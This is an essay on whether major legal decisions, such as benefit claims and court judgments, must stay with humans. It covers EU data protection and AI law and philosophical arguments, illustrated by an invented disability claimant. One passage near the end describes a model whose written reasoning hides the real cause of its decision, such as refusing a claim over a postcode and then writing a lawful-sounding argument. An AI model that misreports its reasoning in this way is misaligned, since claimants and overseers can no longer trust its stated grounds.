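# Keeping major legal decisions with humans: the arguments, and the human-centric principles in EU data protection and AI law

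## What it means for a person or a machine to make a legal decision

A major legal decision is a decision by a court, a public authority or a powerful private body that fixes or seriously affects a person's rights, liberty, income or status. Examples include a prison sentence and the refusal of a visa, a benefit or a mortgage. For most of history, only people made such decisions. Software now makes some of them and does much of the work that leads to others, and lawmakers, judges and scholars disagree about how far this should go. Many of them support a right to a human decision, meaning a claim to have a person make the decision or review it with power to change it. *The right to human decision*, a paper listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay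 among those that have endorsed such a right.

What the right amounts to depends on when a person, and when a machine, has made a decision. An invented case helps here.

### One claim under four arrangements

Ilse is fifty-two and worked in a warehouse until she damaged her spine. She claims a disability benefit, which a public agency pays to people whose condition keeps them from regular work. Her file holds a claim form, a letter from her doctor, two hospital reports and her work history.

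In the simplest arrangement, a caseworker reads the file, calls Ilse to ask what a bad day is like, applies the rules, and grants or refuses the claim. A computer may store the file and print the letter, but it plays no part in the judgement.

Software might give the caseworker a risk score. It compares Ilse's file with thousands of earlier ones and estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely her claim is to fail the agency's test. Her score is 71, and the caseworker reads the file with that number at the top of the screen before deciding. This is decision support, in which a system supplies a score, a summary or a draft to a person who formally decides. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes such a design for humanitarian aid, in which software ranks requests and builds a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

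In another arrangement, the system itself grants or refuses. Each letter goes out two days later, and until then a caseworker can stop or change it.

Suppose this caseworker falls ill and nobody takes over. If the caseworker was deciding, alone or with a score, Ilse's claim waits, but if the caseworker was only monitoring the system, the refusal goes out on time. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system decides by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. An older scale of automation levels puts the two next to each other. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On that scale, the step is one more degree of machine authority,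 but Baum and Laux think it changes the kind of role the human has. Ilse's case supports them, because the caseworker's absence only delays her claim in the first arrangement but can lose her the benefit in the second.

Monitoring also differs in when it happens. If the caseworker only checks a sample of letters every Friday, after they have gone out, she may notice that the system is too harsh on back injuries and have it adjusted. That would help later claimants but not Ilse, whose refusal has already taken effect.

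Last, take the caseworker away. The system reads the form, pulls the records, computes a result and sends the letter. This is a solely automated decision, one reached with no meaningful human involvement. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives almost this case as an example in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance that it updated in March 2026: a system that evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. (The United Kingdom has its own version of the EU's data protection law and amended it in 2025, so the ICO's guidance covers British law only. But the Dutch authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) reads the EU's word "solely" the same way.)

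A decision can legally count as solely automated even when a person is involved. According to the ICO, a person must assess each decision before it takes effect, and spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. So if the monitoring caseworker scrolled past Ilse's letter among four hundred others, her refusal was probably a solely automated decision. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), a joint text by data protection authorities from around the world, treats a decision as fully automated if it lacks sufficient and meaningful human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar point. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of an EDPS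 report, lists as a myth the belief that human supervision means a decision is not automated.

### Why the border is unclear

A human's approval can add nothing to a machine's decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a scenario in which a human supervisor must officially approve every benefit decision. The agency has cut its staff, and the remaining officers cannot keep up with the volume, so they approve most of the system's decisions without meaningful review. By Baum and Laux's definitions, those officers are still in the loop because no decision takes effect without their approval, even if they give it without considering the claimant's case.

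EU data protection authorities anticipated this. In 2017 their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, drafted guidance under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", a line that the campaign group Privacy International (2017) quoted with approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a professional association's summary, explains. The Global Privacy Assembly has since added practical conditions, among them enough time, a reasonable workload, the relevant information in a usable form, and no fear of repercussions for disagreeing. Meaningful human involvement, then, is involvement by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. For Ilse that means a caseworker who may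 grant a claim with a score of 71, knows what the score leaves out, has the hospital reports open and can spend more than forty seconds on them. (Whether such a caseworker would in fact depart from the score is a separate matter, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.)

The distinction between human and machine decisions is also blurred because a machine's decisions depend on choices people have made. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) finds value judgements in the collection of data, the modelling and the interpretation of results. In Ilse's case, somebody chose to ask how far she can walk on an average day, although one day in three she cannot get out of bed. Somebody also chose to have the system predict what caseworkers decided in past claims rather than which refusals would survive an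 appeal, and the two could give Ilse different scores. If the agency lets the system refuse claims on its own, somebody must also set a threshold. Ilse is refused if it is 70 but would get her benefit if it were 75. In a sense, a person decided her claim at a meeting a year and a half earlier, without having heard of her.

The ICO does not count designing the system as human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a particular person and so cannot directly change a particular outcome. Merely typing in the data does not count either. But the ICO also says that when a business decides in advance which payment cards to take, and software then accepts or rejects cards on that basis, the human made the decision. By that reasoning, a fixed rule that nobody living abroad may receive the benefit is a human decision even when software applies it, while the score of 71 is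 a machine decision. A table of forty weighted questions, with every weight set by officials, is much harder to classify, because it evaluates Ilse's personal circumstances but everything in it was put there by people.

When a machine supports a human decision, it can be hard to tell which of them made it. Baum and Laux note that the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. The decision may therefore have been made before a caseworker gets involved. The machine can also shape what the caseworker sees. Suppose Ilse's medical records run to three hundred pages and the caseworker reads a one-page AI summary. Baum and Laux ask whether the caseworker could have formed the same judgement by independent means. If so, person and machine are working side by side; if not, the judgement is partly the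 machine's, even if a person signs it. They allow that this is a matter of degree, and *The right to human decision* likewise predicts that hybrid decision-makers will blur the line further. Baum and Laux's question is a better test than whether a person signed the decision, though a claimant who sees only the letter has little chance of answering it.

### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions in advance, and a right to exclude machines from whole classes of decision.

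If Ilse can contest the decision, the machine refuses her first and a person reviews the refusal afterwards. But *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points to a gap in the EU's rules. If a person can invoke the right to contest separately from the right to human intervention, the agency could answer a challenge with a new decision that involves no human. The delay matters too, because Ilse may have gone months without income by the time a reviewer reaches her file, and the Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if recourse comes only after the person has felt the decision's effects.

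An opt-out would let Ilse ask for a caseworker when she files the claim. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, includes a right to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. But Ilse has to know that a machine would otherwise decide, and has to guess whether the caseworker or the machine would treat her better.

Exclusion takes the choice away from her, since the legislature or the government makes it for everyone. Canada comes close. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the country's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal institutions, requires a human to make the final decision whenever a system falls into either of the two highest impact levels. But a federal agency may still use software before that decision, so the directive excludes the machine only from the last step. A full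 exclusion would also remove Ilse's risk score. *AllotNet* shows that exclusion can also apply in one direction, so that the machine may move a case forward but not refuse it. The reason is that wrongly moving a case forward wastes a trip, while wrongly refusing one deprives a person of aid.

### The EU's two laws and its court

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how companies, public authorities and courts handle information about identifiable people. A separate directive covers the police and criminal prosecution. The GDPR is based on the idea that the processing of personal data "should be designed to serve mankind". Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

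The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and sets strict duties for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and the class includes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Human oversight is one of the duties, and it means supervision by people who can understand, disregard, override or stop the system. The Act's stated aims include promoting "human-centric" AI, the EU's label for AI that serves people, respects their rights and leaves them in control. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties for systems like the one that scored Ilse. Those duties apply only from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

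The Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law so that it means the same in every member state. A national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court, so a judge hearing Ilse's appeal could ask whether her score was already a decision. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is a separate court that hears cases under a different treaty.

### Four positions

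Some people hold that everyone is entitled to have a human judge their legal case, even if software would judge it more accurately. *Personal Data as a Human Right* defends the milder view that humans should keep the final say, or at least a power of review, over decisions in credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services.

Others would give the decision to whichever decides better, human or machine. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, since she sees significant evidence that automation works in health care, transport, finance and public administration. If the machine makes fewer mistakes about disability, a rule that sends Ilse to a caseworker may leave her worse off.

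The EU has taken a middle course by letting a machine take part in the decision under human safeguards. The EU's own data protection supervisor says in a checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs and carries it out (EDPS, 2026). The Global Privacy Assembly warns that oversight will not fix a system that was badly designed or unsuitable for its task.

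A fourth group doubts that the safeguards work even then. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reviews the reasons for wanting a human decision, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". As a remedy, Adam-Prassl proposes placing people before, after and above the loop, with legal means to frame what the machine does and to contest the result.

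## The argument that only a person may judge another person

The simplest reason to keep machines from judging people is that they make mistakes, but this reason weakens as machines improve. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as head of civil justice in England and Wales, called it safe to assume that machine-made decisions will become at least as reliable as human ones in many areas, probably before long. Vos still holds that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). Holding both views requires an argument for human judges that still applies when the machine is right. In *Some Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, Jones (2024), an arbitrator and a judge of Singapore's international commercial court, argues that even a hypothetical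 "perfect AI" should not displace the human element in law.

Suppose Ilse appeals against the refusal of her disability benefit, and an automated system decides such appeals correctly more often than any judge does. If the system decides her appeal correctly, has anyone wronged her?

### Weizenbaum's question and McCarthy's

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a chatbot called Eliza in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and Weizenbaum thought of it mainly as a parody. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023) recounts that his secretary asked him for privacy so that she could confide in the program, and that articles in medical journals looked forward to clinics using better versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. This appalled Weizenbaum, who wondered how a psychologist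 must see therapy to consider handing it to a machine.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should ask whether there are objectives "not properly assignable to machines" instead of trying to predict what computers will be able to do. He held that some human functions require respect, understanding or love, which technical success cannot supply because they are not technical problems. He concluded that nobody should give those functions to a computer, however well it performs.

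Weizenbaum's book discusses judges because of a dispute with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. McCarthy had asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene. In a hostile review, McCarthy stood by his answer, conceding only that it might take time before we could tell a computer what judges know, and that his claim was safest for things one human can reliably teach another.

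McCarthy and Weizenbaum were partly addressing different questions, since McCarthy was asking about knowledge and Weizenbaum about what people may hand over to a machine. But Weizenbaum also thought that a person learns some things only by having a body and growing up among other people, and that nobody can put all of that into words for a machine. This argument is weaker now, because developers have since trained language models on an enormous number of people's accounts of being ill, poor, bereaved or on trial, far more than anyone could have told a computer in 1976. It is still an open question whether those accounts contain everything a judge needs. Weizenbaum's moral claim is unaffected, because he would have refused to let a machine judge even if McCarthy had been right about what it could learn.

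McCarthy's better objection was to the moral claim itself. He wrote that moral condemnation that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by whoever holds authority. Weizenbaum gave no test for deciding which functions should be forbidden to computers. Respect also matters when a bank clerk refuses someone an overdraft, yet few people would ban software from making that decision. A defender can reply that a vague boundary may still have clear cases on either side, and that sentencing someone to prison is one of the clearest. That is fair, but it doesn't settle hard cases such as Ilse's. To settle hers, we would need to know exactly what a claimant loses when no person decides.

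One recent answer is conscious experience. In *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, Neilson (2026) reports that Peter Quinlan, an Australian chief justice, had an AI rewrite a favourite poem as lyrics in the style of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. Quinlan found that the result lacked qualia, the raw feel of experience, and thought their absence could make law "inhuman". This would be a permanent objection only if machines can never be conscious, which nobody has shown. It also doesn't explain why a judge's inner experience should matter to Ilse if that experience doesn't change the outcome.

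### Tasioulas on the value of the process

Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to provide that explanation. The lecture narrows Weizenbaum's question to whether people have a human right to have other humans take certain decisions. Tasioulas argues against scholars who look only at results, such as the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge once its judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judgments do. Tasioulas is willing to suppose that an AI will one day pass that test, but replies that the process of judging has value apart from its result. Part of that value depends on a capacity only humans have, which Tasioulas calls rational autonomy: the ability to step back from one's inclinations and from accepted practice, examine them, and choose accordingly. On this view, replacing the human judge loses something even when the result is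 identical.

Tasioulas finds this value in explanation, answerability and solidarity.

A litigant wants to understand the reasons for a decision so that she can check it against the law, challenge it if it is unlawful, and see that the judge took her arguments into account. With machine learning, there may be no explanation that even the designers understand, or only one too technical for her to follow. The explanation may also be of the wrong kind. Tasioulas gives the example of an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. Another example is Lex Machina, which predicts the results of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, using such facts as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. If a system dismissed her appeal because of which law firm had filed it, the dismissal might still be the right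 result, but that reason would not justify it.

Answerability means that somebody takes responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas argues that punishing criminals is a mark of respect because it treats them as responsible for what they did, as we do not treat small children or animals. The fullest form of that respect may require that whoever passes the sentence can take responsibility too. The people who design and deploy an AI judge bear some responsibility for it, but that responsibility is spread across many people and remote from any one case, whereas a human judge answers directly for the sentence given to a particular person.

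Solidarity is harder to define. Tasioulas means that officials and citizens use the same ability when they deal with the law. Ilse reads the rule on disability to work out where she stands, and a judge reads the same rule to decide, so each can recognise the other as someone reasoning about the same thing. In the academic version of the argument, the corresponding idea is called reciprocity. Mercy is a clearer example. A judge who is lenient because a defendant had an abusive childhood may be thinking that they could have ended up in the same place themselves. A system could hand down the same sentence, but it would not express that fellow feeling, because the system doesn't share the human condition.

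Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal raises the jury as a counterexample in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*. A jury doesn't explain its verdict, and nobody can test whether it followed the judge's directions as it is supposed to. Yet people accept jury verdicts in the most serious criminal cases. Stern infers that the problem with automated judgment may be the total absence of the human and moral framework that people associate with justice, rather than the lack of an explanation.

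Stern's suggestion preserves Tasioulas's conclusion, but without some of the reasons for it. If juries are acceptable, explanation is not essential. Answerability also looks doubtful as a reason, since jurors never have to defend their verdict. Solidarity is unaffected, so the conclusion would have to depend mostly on it.

A sceptic can also complain that Tasioulas compares machines with an ideal judge. The overworked officer who approves four hundred letters in an afternoon explains nothing and feels no solidarity with anybody. Tasioulas's answer is that we can at least intelligibly *hope* for these qualities from people, and cannot from an AI system. That is a good reason to hire more officers and train them better. It is a much weaker reason for Ilse to prefer the officer she will actually get. (The American scholar Aziz Huq goes further and disputes that taking part in a decision and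 receiving reasons for it require a human decider in the first place.)

Tasioulas allows that a better result can outweigh the human process. The right would not cover traffic lights, and if judges got the law systematically wrong, solidarity with them might be worth nothing. The case for a human decision is stronger when the decision is complex, requires balancing different values and seriously affects someone. Depending on its strength, that case might justify an opt-out, an appeal to a human, or a ban on the machine. Tasioulas also suggests that part of the right may belong to people collectively, as a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions to humans, with each society largely free to choose which. On that version, an agency could automate Ilse's claim without wronging her, provided that enough other decisions stayed with people, but campaigners for a right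 to a human decision usually want a stronger right.

### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, give solidarity a more definite and more political form. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they accept that arguments from human accuracy will weaken, and look for one that won't. They start from the premise that citizens of a democracy are equals who govern one another. They argue that equals may judge one another only if the roles could be reversed, so that whoever decides is also exposed to decisions of that kind. A machine can't go to prison or lose its income, so in their view it may not judge people, however accurate it is.

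Their main example is the criminal jury, which was a problem for Tasioulas's argument but supports theirs. Jurors give no reasons, but they know that any of them could be a defendant next year. If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, this is a large part of the human framework that Stern thought people were missing in machines. The argument also covers administrative decisions, since Ilse's caseworker could injure her own spine and have to fill in the same form.

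Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a legal philosopher who also opposes AI judges, rejected this argument in a 2023 reply. He agreed that role reversal is an ideal of democratic government, but thought it mattered as a means to other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, people who could face a harsh rule themselves have a motive not to apply it carelessly. A machine has no interest of its own to protect, so it may not need that restraint. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they are describing a relationship between equals, not a way to produce careful decisions. Neither side can prove the other wrong, because they disagree about whether being judged by an equal is valuable in itself or only as a safeguard that engineers might replace.

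Many human decisions also fail the test if role reversal has to be a real possibility. A citizen who orders a deportation cannot be in the deportee's position, because states do not normally deport their own citizens. A judge with a secure salary and a good pension will probably never need Ilse's benefit. If it is enough that the judge *might have been* born abroad or born poor, these decisions pass and a machine still fails. But the requirement is then quite weak, and it is no longer obvious that it would make a judge more careful.

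Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen hold a related view, that only a member of a community can judge its members. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that colonial judges were able to judge people whose community they did not belong to. This counts against a claim about who is *capable* of judging, but it is poor evidence about who *ought* to judge, since hardly anyone now considers colonial courts legitimate.

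### The right result on the wrong grounds

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that a machine can be perfectly accurate. It starts with two imaginary judges who always correctly predict what a human judge would have written. A Martian knows the position of every particle and every law of physics, and can calculate what ink marks the human judge's printer would have produced. A "syntax monster" knows every statistical pattern in every text ever written, and can predict the same judgment word for word.

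Suppose the Martian and the monster each order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only reply that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster that certain characters tend to follow others. Neither tries to explain why Tom *ought* to pay, which is what he wanted to know. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle. A human judge who explained a harsh sentence by saying that she had missed lunch would also fail to answer the question, but she can also point to a rule.

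Ebrahimi Afrouzi sums up the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Human decisions can easily rest at least partly on normative grounds, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value, and often do.
2. A decision that rests on no normative ground at all is undesirable.
3. AI decisions rest on correlations and so have no normative ground at all. They are therefore undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be.

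The argument sets a deliberately low standard. The grounds for a decision don't have to be good, so even a clerk who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets it. But the conclusion is broad enough to count against existing practices in which judges copy payment orders out of software, and perhaps against automated loan decisions. It doesn't count against breathalysers or traffic lights, because the demand comes from the law and the device only supplies a fact.

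The natural objection, following Volokh's position, is that Tom has no reason to care how an AI judge arrived at the reasons in its opinion if they are persuasive. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons supplied afterwards are not the basis of the decision, and that the basis matters most when the law doesn't settle the case. Several results may then be defensible, and one is right partly because a fair process of reasoning led to it. Having a human check whether the opinion justifies the result doesn't help, because the human would have to decide the whole case again, which would make the machine redundant.

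A different reply is that human judges are no better, since their decisions come from neurons and their published reasons may be rationalisations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that normative reasoning happens at the level of conscious thought, and that neurons should be compared to the electricity in a computer's circuits. He calls the objection from juries powerful. He suggests a few possible answers, such as that jurors decide only facts or that each vote has its own secret rationale, but admits that he may have to limit the argument to trials without a jury.

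At about the time the paper came out, developers began to release models that write a chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether the argument still holds. Ebrahimi Afrouzi maintains that no advance can make a difference, because better data and design only make a system's predictions more accurate and do not change how it reasons.

In Ilse's appeal, the model writes that the benefit goes to people who cannot work regularly, then that someone who cannot get out of bed one day in three cannot work regularly, and then that the appeal should succeed. It computes each word from the words before it, including the ones that state the rule, so a stricter rule may well change the result. If it does, the rule is among the causes of the decision, and the model has done something very like the mechanical rule-following that was enough for the clerk. The claim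 that its decision has no normative element *whatsoever* therefore seems too strong.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that each step is still only a prediction about which words come next. But he rejects this kind of argument when someone makes it about human judges. If neurons are the wrong level at which to look for a judge's reasons, then word statistics may be the wrong level at which to look for a model's. His answer is that computation reduces to what happens in the circuits, while thought does not reduce to what happens in the brain. This position is contested in the philosophy of mind, and it is hard to reconcile with his assurance elsewhere that the argument assumes nothing about how human brains work. His general description of AI as a device for predicting what humans would do or approve of also fits less well when developers train a model by rewarding answers that a separate check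 has found correct.

A serious practical worry remains, because a model's written steps do not always accurately record what produced its answer. It might produce a refusal because of Ilse's postcode and then write a lawful-sounding argument for it, in which case Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection applies in full. Researchers can look for this by altering the steps and seeing whether the answer changes with them. The argument therefore works well against a pure predictor, such as the software that gave Ilse a score of 71 by comparing her file with old ones. Whether it works against a model that reasons in steps is a factual question about the particular system, and better engineering could change the answer.

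### Deciding in the name of the state

According to the argument from legitimacy, a judgment binds people because it is an act of the state. The state acts through the people it has appointed, and no state has appointed an AI system to be a judge. Whatever the system produces is therefore not a judgment, regardless of how the system thinks and even if every word is correct. A law professor's flawless opinion on Ilse's appeal would not entitle her to any money either. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, observes that AI can present the facts, state the law and give a legal opinion like a judge, but still considers it structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making. Appleby (2026), in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes judges as "key constitutional actors", and an office of that kind requires more than skill.

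Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that the people, and especially taxpayers, should decide what the office of judge requires, rather than the judges themselves. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), he calls the replacement of judges by AI a "democratic question". He expects a "tsunami" of small claims, because AI can now draft one in seconds while a court needs far longer just to read it, and he doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges. If a parliament responded with a statute that gave an AI system's rulings the force of judgments, the system would have its authority from the same source as a judge does. As it stands, the argument from legitimacy holds however capable AI becomes, but it only describes the current law and doesn't show that a legislature would be wrong to change it.

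Defenders of the argument can reply that a statute gives someone or something power without making the holder fit to have it. A judge swears an oath, signs the judgment and can lose office for misconduct, and switching off a program is not much like dismissing a judge. This is Tasioulas's point about answerability again, so it is only as strong as that point.

Judicial independence is a better argument for keeping human judges. Stern quotes a warning from the UN Special Rapporteur on judicial independence that governments and even private companies could undermine the courts through the design, training and deployment of AI. A minister who wants to influence a thousand human judges has to reach each of them, and some will refuse and tell the newspapers, whereas influencing a single AI system might take only one change to the software. Stern adds that where politicians have already captured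 the courts, human judges may have political loyalties that their published reasons conceal, and AI might then have advantages that it would lack in a country with independent judges. Whether human judges or AI would be safer depends on who controls the system and whether outsiders can inspect it.

### Whether a "tribunal" must be human

Lawyers can try to avoid these philosophical disputes by relying on legal texts. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses nearly the same words. Neither mentions a human being. *An Adjudicator's Toolkit* quotes Vos asking whether a machine-made decision could "ever be properly regarded" as coming from such a tribunal.

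Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a 2026 English-language article, argues that a machine could not serve as a judge under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention dates from 1950, when non-human judges were science fiction, so its drafters assumed that judges would be human and saw no need to say so. A court must also genuinely hear and consider the parties' arguments, which Farooqui thinks a machine would struggle to do. Farooqui draws on Marcin Górski, who argues that an AI can never be independent because it remains a tool of the people who program or train it, and on Zou and Lefley, who derive the right to a human judge from human dignity. Europe's bar associations called in 2021 for a guaranteed right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings, and the UN Special Rapporteur has since written that the right to an independent tribunal "requires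 access to a human judge".

None of this is binding, and Farooqui acknowledges that European courts have not yet faced the question. Farooqui objects that an algorithmic judge could not explain itself in accessible language or undergo cross-examination. But language models easily write accessible explanations (the problem is whether the explanations are true), and litigants don't cross-examine human judges either. The appeal to the drafters' assumptions is not decisive, since the Strasbourg court reads the Convention in the light of present-day conditions. The court has also long defined a tribunal by its function, as a body that decides matters within its competence on the basis of rules of law and after a prescribed procedure, and a machine might fit that definition.

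A 2020 judgment on the appointment of judges in Iceland offers a better textual argument than the word "tribunal" alone. The Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. A machine's competence could be tested, but moral integrity is hard to attribute to anything that cannot be tempted. The court was not considering AI, so the passage does not settle whether a judge must be human. A South African judge has recently gone some way in the same direction, holding that a judgment must reflect "the Judge's considered view", according to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*.

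Article 47 of the Charter would probably follow Article 6 of the Convention, because the Charter gives rights that correspond to Convention rights the same meaning and scope. EU law may protect people further, and Article 47 already covers any right that EU law guarantees, while Article 6 is limited to civil rights and criminal charges.

Even if this point were fully accepted, most major legal decisions would be unaffected, because both articles are about courts. Under the Convention, an agency that is not a tribunal may make the initial decision, as long as the decision can then be challenged in a court with sufficient power to re-examine it. Ilse could therefore insist on a human judge for her appeal, but not on a human caseworker for her claim, and many people who are refused never appeal.

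### Which arguments depend on the state of the technology

Public statements on this subject tend to mix permanent objections with temporary ones. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in a June 2026 newspaper article that AI should never replace human judges. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argued that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", that a judge's moral and emotional response is important, and that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine.

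The last of these is a prediction about the public. It may be true today, but researchers can test it, and people may get used to machines. Sumption's remark about empathy could mean two things. He may mean that AI fails to notice when a witness is frightened or a claimant is too proud to describe a bad day, which is a defect that developers may fix. Or he may mean that a judge should feel *with* the person in front of her, as one human being with another, in which case no improvement in performance would meet the objection. This second meaning is close to Tasioulas's solidarity and has the same difficulty, because one has to believe that the fellow feeling is worth having even when it doesn't change the result.

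Eric Alston and William Lehr's claim that judgment cannot be reduced to computation is ambiguous in a similar way. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they point to cases that the law did not anticipate, cases where settled facts could fall on either side of a legal line, and cases where the competing considerations have no common measure. They argue that in all of these the judge has to engage with human values that people still dispute and renegotiate. If the claim is about ability, a system that handled such cases well could refute it. The claim is harder to refute if it is about standing, meaning who is entitled to judge. If a society's values are still under negotiation, then perhaps only its members should take part, and a machine should not settle the outcome even if it could predict it perfectly. The argument from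 role reversal is hard to refute for the same reason, since it depends on what the judge is. A better system could answer Tasioulas's complaint about unintelligible explanations, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is less secure than he believes.

One argument becomes stronger as machines improve. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) gives the abstract of an essay by Thomas Smith, an American law professor, about a decision-maker whose software reliably gives better advice than her own judgment. It is rational for her to defer each time. But if she does so for a whole career, in an institution that asks her to justify only departures from the recommendation, she may lose the abilities on which human control depends. Telling her to be braver won't help, because she never lacked courage and each of her decisions was sound.

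This could easily happen at Ilse's agency. A caseworker has to write a memo to grant a claim with a score of 71, but not to refuse it. After ten years of good scores and few memos, nobody in the office could assess a back injury without the software or notice if it started to go wrong. The agency could prevent this by having its staff decide some claims without the software. But if the software is better, the people whose claims were picked would get worse decisions so that the caseworkers could stay in practice.

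## The argument that people are owed a good decision, whoever makes it

The opposing view is that the state owes people a good decision, and that who makes it matters only if that affects its quality. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has worked out this view in detail. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four justifications for a general right to a human decision and finds them all insufficient.

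Huq starts with a case that seems to favour a right to a human decision. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance, and an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq doesn't deny that the machine failed her, but he asks whether the right would make such failures rarer overall.

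Huq considers only government decisions that machine learning could plausibly handle, and his main examples are bail and welfare claims. Officials make these decisions in large numbers, the decisions depend on prediction, and there are enough past cases to learn from. He also defines the right to a human decision narrowly, as requiring a person to step in after the machine has classified somebody. Human involvement in designing the system is not enough, so in practice it is a right to a review.

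### Huq's four tests

**Accuracy.** Huq thinks that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, which makes the right to a human decision harder to justify. He adds that nobody is entitled to a correct result under American law. Even a criminal defendant is entitled only to a process that keeps mistakes acceptably rare, since proof beyond reasonable doubt still allows some wrongful convictions. If Ilse can demand only a process with a low error rate, and the machine's rate is lower, the machine meets her demand better. Huq takes seriously the concern that a machine's mistakes may fall mostly on one race or class. But human decisions can have the same fault, with more mistakes in total.

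People may value being heard even when it doesn't change the decision. Huq doubts that this supports a right to a human decision, because a human hearing can be humiliating. A stranger may go through a welfare claimant's failings and rank her in a few minutes, and she may prefer software that has no opinion of her. Huq also dismisses the hope for mercy, arguing that nobody is entitled to it. That dismissal is too quick, because a person may have no right to mercy and still have a right to a decision-maker who can show it, which is closer to what Tasioulas had in mind.

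Being heard can also change the result, because the claimant may know something that isn't in the database. Huq answers that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so an unexpected fact makes no difference. And if the system lacks information that many claimants could supply, the agency should add it to the data. In Ilse's case, a new question about bad days would help every later claimant, including those who would never have appealed. But somebody first has to notice that the question is missing, and complaints are one way this happens. Huq allows that individual reviews may help to reveal such gaps.

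**Reasoned and individual treatment.** Perhaps the state should give reasons whenever it acts against someone. Huq points out that it often gives none, for instance when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that an algorithm's decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose its data and target. But those are reasons for building the system a certain way, and Ilse wants to know why it refused her.

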